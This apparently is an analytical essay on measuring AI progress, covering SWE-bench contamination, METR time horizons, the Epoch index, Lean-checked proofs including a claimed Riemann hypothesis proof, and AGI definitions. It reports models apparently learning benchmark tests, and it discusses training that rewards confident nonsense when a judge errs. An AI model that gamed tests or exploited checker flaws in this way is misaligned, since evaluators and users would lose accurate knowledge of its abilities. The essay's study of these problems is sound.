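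The disguise experiment partly supports each explanation. All four models kept roughly three-quarters or more of their original score, and one still solved two-thirds of Verified, compared with Claude 2's 1.96% on the original benchmark in 2023, so most of the rise must be real. But the smallest fall, 6.0 points, is as large as the whole gain in the best score over the six months before OpenAI gave up on Verified, which makes that gain poor evidence of better programming.

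GPT-5.4-mini solved 47% of the problems in Verified but only 17% of problems newer than the model. The gap could mean that the Verified problems were in its training data, or that the new problems are harder, as the new pictures were in the ImageNet replication. Testing older and newer models on both sets would help separate these explanations, because a model released after the new problems appeared could have been trained on those too.

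The best evidence that models learned the test is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Skill alone should not be enough to solve these problems, because they depend on unstated requirements. An agent might occasionally guess such a requirement, but it is unlikely to guess correctly on 31 problems.

However, Epoch AI finds that scores on very different benchmarks rise together. Companies could produce that pattern by training for each subject separately. But models have also improved at Epoch AI's puzzles, which companies are less likely to have trained for because they come from a game it has not named. Models also rebuild large programs nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones, although they have seen much less code in the rare ones.

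The best score on Pro rose by 57 points. By the engineers' higher count, broken tasks can explain at most 34 of those points, and only if models went from failing all of the broken tasks to passing all of them. At least 23 points came from tasks that the audit did not find broken. Memorization could explain part of those 23 points, though OpenAI's earlier search had found less of it in Pro than in Verified, and no model could recite a complete repair.

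## METR's time horizon: looking for a unit of AI ability

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro cannot extend the record of SWE-bench Verified, because Pro is a harder test and nobody knows how much harder.

General-knowledge tests have the same problem. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) tracks scores on MMLU, a test with questions on subjects from history to genetics. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores had little room left to rise. Researchers then published a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best score rose from 13.4% to 44.7% in about a year. We can't tell from these figures whether models improved faster in the first period or the second.

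In March 2025 METR proposed measuring AI ability in a unit that has meaning outside any one test, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

### How METR measures a horizon

For the first version, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, used 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. Examples include:

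- 3 seconds: pick the file of commands from a list of four file names;
- 9 minutes: find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation;
- 56 minutes: write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples;
- 8 hours: rewrite part of a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming to make it 30 times faster.

Skilled people made more than 800 attempts at the tasks, spending 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long. AI agents then tried each task several times, and a program marked the results.

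METR fits a logistic curve to each model's passes and failures. Let p(t) be the chance that the model completes a task of length t. Then

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from two minutes to four.

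If a model has a 60-minute horizon and a β of 0.6, a 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so its exponent is −1.2 and the chance of success is about 77%. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, and the chance falls to 23%. An 80% chance requires β(log₂ h − log₂ t) to equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, and 60 minutes halved 2.3 times is about 12 minutes. The same model therefore has a horizon of an hour at 50% reliability and about 12 minutes at 80%. Kwa and colleagues found about the same fivefold difference in their data.

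A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which models usually finish several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across such tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third. The human times are those of people new to the work. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

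### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

METR has changed the tasks and the statistics several times since 2025, so the figures below don't all come from the same test.

| Date | Tasks | Model | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes | 7 months, since 2019 |
| January 2026 | 228 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours (interval 2.8 to 12) | 4.3 months, since 2023 |
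| February 2026 | 228 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) | |
| November 2026 | new, harder tasks | best public models | up to 27 hours | 3.6 months |

The January revision, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), more than doubled the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. It also changed the estimates for existing models. One version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to chance. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

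A month later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at roughly twice the previous best. By May it had added a warning to its chart that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, because the tasks had become almost too easy for the models.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on much longer tasks. On tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons doubled about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

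METR also set tasks that require judgement, which matter for whether AI can automate AI research. It had studied that question inside one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

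Models are improving at this work too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can pass that bar and still not be worth using. METR also has no doubling time for judgement, and Matt Putz, one of its researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Why the interval for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours

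To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few failures to use in estimating its horizon.

Suppose the set contained ten tasks of 16 hours each, and β were again 0.6. A model with a 5-hour horizon would complete 2.7 of them on average, a model with a 12-hour horizon 4.4, and a model with a 66-hour horizon 7.7. Models with horizons of 5 and 66 hours would therefore differ by only five tasks on average, and luck could easily change a model's count by one or two. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 8 hours or about 20.

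The choice of curve also matters more near the end of the range. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. When the analyst changed all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The easy failures had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve stays above 50% success for longer. Part of the 12-hour estimate therefore came from an auxiliary assumption about the shape of the curve. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, another reasonable choice, reduced the estimate to about 7 hours. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how few of them there are.

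The human times are also uncertain. METR had timed people successfully on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set and relied on estimates for the rest. The analyst found that four in five such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Because the estimates are noisy, the tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose length someone overestimated, which would make the best models look better than they are. Correcting for this might lower those models' horizons by about 30%, but the analyst could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

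These errors affect the trend less than they affect the individual horizons. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the trend by making the human times for those tasks too short relative to the rest.

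The obvious remedy is to time more people on longer tasks, but this is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee puts the cost of one attempt at a 160-hour task at $8,000 or more, assuming a good programmer will take a month off to do it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks. That would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, which implies paying specialists more than $300 an hour. METR also averages only the times of successful attempts, and in the original study only 286 of the 558 attempts on the longer sets of tasks succeeded.

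### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has an approach that doesn't require timing anyone. Its capability index combines results from many benchmarks using item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. The method estimates the ability C of every model and the difficulty D of every benchmark together, choosing values that best reproduce the known scores. In its standard form the predicted score is

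1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where α describes how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. METR's formula has the same shape, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. Epoch AI instead infers difficulty from the models' scores.

Models that have taken more than one benchmark link those benchmarks. Suppose α is 1 for every test. An older model scores 90% on an easy test and 50% on a medium one, while a newer model scores 90% on the medium test and 50% on a hard one. A score of 50% means that the model's ability equals the test's difficulty, and a score of 90% means that ability is 2.2 units above difficulty. The older model's ability therefore equals the medium test's difficulty, and the newer model's ability and the hard test's difficulty are both 2.2 units higher. The older model never took the hard test, but the formula predicts that it would score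 10%, which anyone with access to the model could check.

This solves the problem of MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, provided that enough models have taken both. But the units have no meaning outside the index. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best. The score shows an improvement, but it is harder to picture than a 27-hour task because it doesn't show what the model can now do.

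The index also measures ability as a single quantity, although models can improve in one subject and not in another. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of the measures it examined, but all three relied heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies have concentrated on those subjects, partly because a computer can check the answers and the results can be used automatically in training. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check.

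### Are the tasks too tidy?

The time-horizon chart has strongly influenced people's expectations. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". People often share it to suggest that models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That conclusion requires the tasks to resemble the workers' jobs, but they differ in important ways. METR's scored tasks come with complete instructions and a program that marks the result, while an employee often has to find out what needs doing, deal with other people and cope when the goal changes.

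To test how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features such as limited resources or a situation that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but their success improved at a similar pace on both. METR has since found that time horizons have also grown exponentially in other fields, though their lengths differ widely. These results are fairly good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on tidiness alone, though even the messier tasks in the original study were scored automatically.

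The method doesn't work everywhere. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that when METR tried it on video-understanding tasks, how long a task took people had little connection with whether a model succeeded. A two-hour task was not reliably harder for a model than a ten-minute one, so a horizon calculated from such data would mean very little. The paper adds that another team found a similarly weak connection across a broad range of economically relevant work.

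### Equal steps and equal gains

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, as a thermometer does when each additional degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. Like Hardt, Lewis trusts benchmarks to rank models but not to show how much better one is than another. If Lewis is right, nobody has the scale needed to judge claims about the shape of the progress curve, such as "AI is improving exponentially" or "AI progress is slowing down."

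Nguyen and Fithian found an example in METR's data. They let the relationship between human time and difficulty for a model curve, whereas METR's formula keeps it straight. Tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. Their version also predicted held-out results better than METR's on all 12 measures they used.

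One reply is that the horizon does have equal steps, because hours do. "The horizon on these tasks doubles every four months" is a claim about human working time, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Lewis's objection applies to the further claim that the models' ability itself is growing exponentially. The two main measures suggest different shapes for the same progress. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year, which is a straight line, while METR's horizons curve steeply upwards unless plotted on a logarithmic scale. Neither shape is the true one, so anyone making a claim about speed has to name the measure, much as anyone claiming 95% accuracy in image classification has to name the test set.

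### Shorter horizons at work

In November 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the trend with data OpenAI and Google had published on how often their models succeed at tasks from the companies' own work. Naam used the 80% horizon and converted the same models' scores on Epoch AI's index to estimate what METR's method would give. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's other figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

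The benchmark side of this comparison was converted from another index rather than measured by METR. Two other differences could account for much of the gap. The first is whose speed sets the human time. If the companies count how long a task would take their own staff, who know the code, the contractor times in METR's study suggest that the companies' horizons should be 5 to 18 times shorter for a model of the same ability. That would leave a gap of about two to eight times.

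The second is the 80% standard, which is very sensitive to tasks that no model could complete, for example because a file is missing. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible, the example model's 50% horizon would fall from 60 minutes to about 40, but its 80% horizon would fall from 12 minutes to less than two and a half. If 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. Naam lists impossible tasks among critics' objections.

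But an employer also deals with missing files and vague requests, so the internal figures may be the better guide to how much work a company can hand over. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reached a similar result at Epoch AI, which tried six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of employees. The internal data don't contradict METR's measurements on its own tasks, but they are strong evidence against reading a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do 27 hours of an employee's work, which METR had also warned against.

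### What would break the trend

METR's original trend has failed as a forecast, because progress was faster than it predicted. A horizon of 50 minutes in early 2025, doubling every seven months, would have been under three hours a year later. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and the low end of its wide interval was above five. Forecasters who allowed for some acceleration also guessed too low, including Cotra, who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The seven-month doubling time was wrong for the period after it was published, though the chart was right that horizons would keep growing, and its supporters tend to treat the result as a success.

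Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so the November update showed no slowdown yet.

A stall would be the easiest result to detect. If the best models of late 2027 still fail most of the long tasks that today's models fail, the trend is over, and METR can check this with its existing tasks. A moderate slowdown is harder to detect. Starting from 27 hours, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months reaches about 270 hours in a year, and one that doubles every seven months reaches about 90 hours. METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, so a measurement of 150 hours would fit both rates.

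After two years the predictions would be about 2,700 hours and 290 hours, which are far enough apart to distinguish. But METR would need tasks that take one person 2,700 hours, or about 16 months of full-time work. A single human attempt would cost at least $135,000 at METR's minimum rate, and by the time the person finished, the time horizon on the faster trend would have grown by another factor of more than 20.

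## Machine-checked proofs: results that anyone can verify

METR cannot time a person on a mathematical problem that no person has solved, but an AI system that solves one has clearly done something people had not. In October 2025, it looked as if AI had solved ten such problems at once. They were among the many hundreds that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. Another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, lists Erdős's problems on a website, which by Epoch AI's count now has 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved.

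eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* records how the wording grew. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that the model had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the problems. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and The Decoder reported that the response was immediate. On Bloom's site, "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a paper with a solution. Weil had deleted the post by 19 October, when *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (Ha, 2025) covered the reaction. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) dates the affair to that weekend. The claim failed quickly because one earlier paper per problem was enough to refute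 it, and GPT-5 had just supplied those papers. Finding them was still useful, since Bloom had missed them.

According to the website of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, people working with AI had solved Erdős problems that were still open by January 2026. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved it every year and that almost all of them are wrong. Yates (2026) adds in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that experts usually need months to check an important proof. This time they needed about a day, because Alpöge had written no paper and published only Lean code.

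### How a proof checker works

In papers, mathematicians leave out steps that other experts can fill in, and referees decide whether the gaps are harmless. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, which leaves no gaps. For example, to prove formally that every multiple of 4 is even, an author takes a number n = 4k and offers 2k as its half. The checker confirms that 4k = 2 × 2k, which meets the definition of "even". Longer proofs consist of many such steps, each of which may cite any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

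Most of Lean's software helps authors write proofs and turns what they write into a complete record of inferences. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks every inference. Only the kernel has to be right, because if the author is careless or dishonest, or another part of Lean has a fault, the kernel should reject any faulty proof that results. Readers therefore don't need to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic. The kernel's check is also much stricter than the tests in SWE-bench, which can pass a faulty repair.

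Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a recent version of nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug in Lean's kernel.

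The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2026) was more pessimistic in *Why is it all in the kernel?*. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura partly answered this by reporting that an OpenAI system specialised in security had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught every one. But those bugs were found by a deliberate search, so they don't show how often a second checker would catch an accidental error.

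By October Lean also came with a checker called con-leche, which has a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. The proof assumes, as most mathematicians do, that standard set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) identifies the remaining weakness as the software that translates con-leche into machine instructions, which could still contain bugs. The developers therefore added a version in another programming language, called con-ron, that is unlikely to be affected by the same bugs.

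### What people still have to read

A kernel can confirm that a statement follows from the rules, but, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns, it cannot confirm that the statement is the one its author meant. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That error would come to light because nobody could prove the statement. An error that made the theorem easier would be more dangerous. If the author had typed n = 4 instead of n ≥ 3, the kernel would have accepted a proof of that case alone, which Fermat settled in the seventeenth century.

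Buzzard also looked at the hundreds of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of 290 results with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for instance, claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code in these cases stated the main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed that the main theorem had been checked.

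Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, make a related complaint about OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the equations of fluid flow. They argue that the formal proof does not follow the written one, so Lean's check of the formal proof is not evidence that the written argument is correct. This matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written proof, but it does not cast doubt on the theorem, provided the formal statement is right.

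The Riemann hypothesis is a good case for a checker because its statement is short. The zeta function begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers s for which the sum has no finite value. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis says that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which puts tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Mathlib's version says that for every complex number s,

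if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = 1/2

The exception for 1 is needed because the zeta function has no proper value there. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months before the proof existed, so nobody could have tailored the statement to the proof. Other theorems are much harder to read. An AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem of algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully.

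People also have to check the axioms, the assumptions that a proof may use without proving. An author who added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could "prove" it in one line. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. For Alpöge's theorems, it listed only the three that ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on.

### Checking 17 million lines

The proof came as 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, on four grounds:

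1. Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two separate programs had confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checkers, in different programming languages, had accepted every step.

Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) logs the first day's checks at MIT. By that evening two independent checkers had accepted the whole proof, and con-leche took only 3 minutes 15 seconds on a large computer. Older copies of con-leche and con-ron stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof because they did not support one construction in the code. Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that another full set of checks found no errors. These checks also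 covered the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function.

Some of the checks relied on Claude. Claude wrote con-leche, under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Those checks alone would be open to fair objection, but Lean's official kernel and nanoda, which both predate con-leche, also accepted the proof. Sutherland published the files so that others could repeat the work, which requires roughly 100 gigabytes of memory. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier proof of 13 million lines, Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a bigger one.

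On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version that proves the same statements in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein reported a day later that six checkers had accepted it, in a run that took five hours.

Human readers are much further behind. Rubinstein's guide to the argument already runs to 265 pages and still leaves thirteen of its hypotheses unproved. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Buzzard said, as quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026). The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight, and that this one therefore isn't a proof. They are right that mathematicians want insight, and Alpöge also calls the release just one step towards explaining the argument. But the zeros of the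 zeta function are on the critical line whether or not the argument meets their definition of "proof".

### True, new, and done by AI

An announcement that AI has solved a famous problem usually claims that the result is true, that it is new, and that the AI produced it. A proof checker settles only the first of these claims.

If GPT-5 had written its ten Erdős solutions in Lean in October 2025, the kernel would have accepted all ten, but Bloom's objection that they were not new would still have applied. Something similar happened in September 2026, when an Anthropic model formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes that the formalization followed a 1995 account of the original proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. It was an impressive translation, and nobody presented the theorem as new. Judging whether a result is new requires knowing the literature. That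 can be hard for an obscure Erdős problem, even for the person who keeps the list, but it is easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because an earlier proof would have made its author famous.

It is harder to say how much of the work the AI did. Alpöge reports having spent years learning every technique that might help with the problem, having the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and steering Claude to the right version of that setting. Then, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." For example, the argument chains together copies of a certain transformation, and Claude proposed using √X of them, where X measures how far along the number line one is counting. Alpöge expects that suggestion to astonish other mathematicians. Alpöge also admits to having little mastery of one of the main subjects involved, and Claude compiled the published timeline.

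This account supports the claim that an expert and Claude proved the theorem together, and that Claude supplied important ideas the expert would not have had, but not that Claude could have proved it from the statement alone. A fair test would be to give the model other problems of similar difficulty with no guidance, or to put a mathematician without Alpöge's background in charge, and count the successes and failures.

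The evidence about credit is also of a weaker kind, because it comes from an employee of the company that gains from it. A photograph that the Associated Press published with *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) shows executives at Nasdaq celebrating Anthropic's stock-market launch on 19 November, the day before the announcement. Alpöge acknowledges an "obvious cynical view" of the timing and says that it is false. Motive doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, because the kernel checks only the proof, but readers have to rely on the employee's account of how credit should be divided, at least until someone publishes the full record of the conversations.

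OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result led to an open dispute of this sort. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress with Alpöge only hours before OpenAI's announcement. Their work built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun. Lean can confirm that both groups' theorems are correct, but it can't show who came up with which ideas.

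Outside mathematics, even checking whether a result is true may take time. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported that the system's function was still unknown in early October. Other biologists can look up the same DNA sequences, but only experiments will show what the enzymes do.

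The claim that the system was new was also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work there, which the team had shared with Claude. A literature search could not have found that work. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to the New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them. If so, the Copenhagen work did not leak by either route. The reply does not address Mestre's own explanation, which could be tested only with a record of the instructions that people gave the agents.

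### Do checkable skills advance first?

The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence of progress than most AI successes in one respect, because people had named it in advance as a warning sign of very capable AI. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Critics therefore can't say that the company went through a long list of famous problems and announced whichever one suited its model. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Many sceptics would agree, but add that most valuable work can't be definitely tested.

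The argument starts from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Lean can score proofs almost without error, but scoring a business strategy requires a human judge or another model, and both make mistakes.

Those mistakes matter most on hard tasks. Suppose 5 of a model's 100 attempts are right. A perfect checker rewards only those 5. A judge who assesses right and wrong attempts with 90% accuracy rewards, on average, 4.5 of the right ones and 9.5 of the wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the rewards go to wrong answers. If 50 of the attempts were right, only a tenth of that judge's rewards would go to wrong answers.

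Benchmark builders also need a reliable way to score answers, so skills that are easy to check are easier both to train and to measure. A chart of benchmark scores will therefore tend to show the skills that are improving fastest. By this argument, measured progress overstates general progress even if every score is correct.

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that critics confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check. Todd argues that checkability is a matter of degree, that the usual training methods still work on tasks that are harder to check but take longer, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others.

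The imperfect judge fits Todd's view better than it first seems to, because a right attempt still has a 90% chance of a reward and a wrong one only 10%. Training therefore favours right answers, though less efficiently, as long as the judge's mistakes are random. If the judge consistently rewards confident, well-written nonsense, more training will produce more of it.

Todd's evidence comes from several fields, and some of it is better than the rest:

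- The non-profit Redwood Research has experts and models score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. The models' scores have been moving steadily closer to the experts', and on the recent trend they would match human experts in the first half of 2028.
- On a benchmark of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 about 16% in November.
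- A test of "research taste" asks models to design experiments that improve an AI system using as little computing power as possible. Progress on it sped up around the start of 2026.
- Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026, and books that are at least a quarter AI-generated now bring in about 10% of book revenue.

The legal results are the most persuasive. They count tasks that models complete, the rise is large, and until recently most people would have said that law depends on expert judgement. The philosophy results show that models are getting better at predicting how experts will rate an argument, which is different from producing a good argument. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks for disagreeing with them. The outcome of the research-taste test is a number that a computer can calculate, so the test is weak evidence about tasks without such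 an outcome. Sales figures show that people buy the work, but they may buy it because it is cheap.

Together, this evidence is enough to reject the claim that AI improves only where a machine can check the answer. METR's finding that models have got better at designing tests of AI ability is further evidence against it. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. The estimate of a couple of years has much less support, because nearly all the evidence comes from skills that people have found a way to score. If some skills are falling further behind because nobody can score them, they would be missing from Todd's list for the same reason.

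Researchers could test this with decisions whose results arrive late. They could ask models and experienced investors to each choose 20 of the same 200 new companies in 2027, seal the choices, and compare how the chosen companies had done by 2032. If Todd is right, models released two or three years after the first group should choose at least as well as the investors. The test would be slow, it would be noisy because luck decides the fate of many young companies, and it would cover only one kind of judgement.

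## AGI: a goal without an agreed test

AI researchers have not agreed on what would count as AGI, although several companies say they are building it. Mathematicians, by contrast, agreed on what would count as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone had one. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman left users to decide whether the model met the definition.

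AGI has several definitions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that could do essentially any work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book that put more weight on learning to solve problems new to the system. Later definitions still differ over whether AGI is about the work a machine can do or about how well it learns.

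### Five proposals

Alan Turing proposed the best-known test in 1950, before the term AGI existed. In his imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI, which rank systems by capability and generality.

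Two later proposals draw on psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores a system on ten abilities that psychologists measure in people. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare systems with a sample of adults on a different list of ten abilities.

| Proposal | What it measures | Who scores it | What would show that a system is not AGI |
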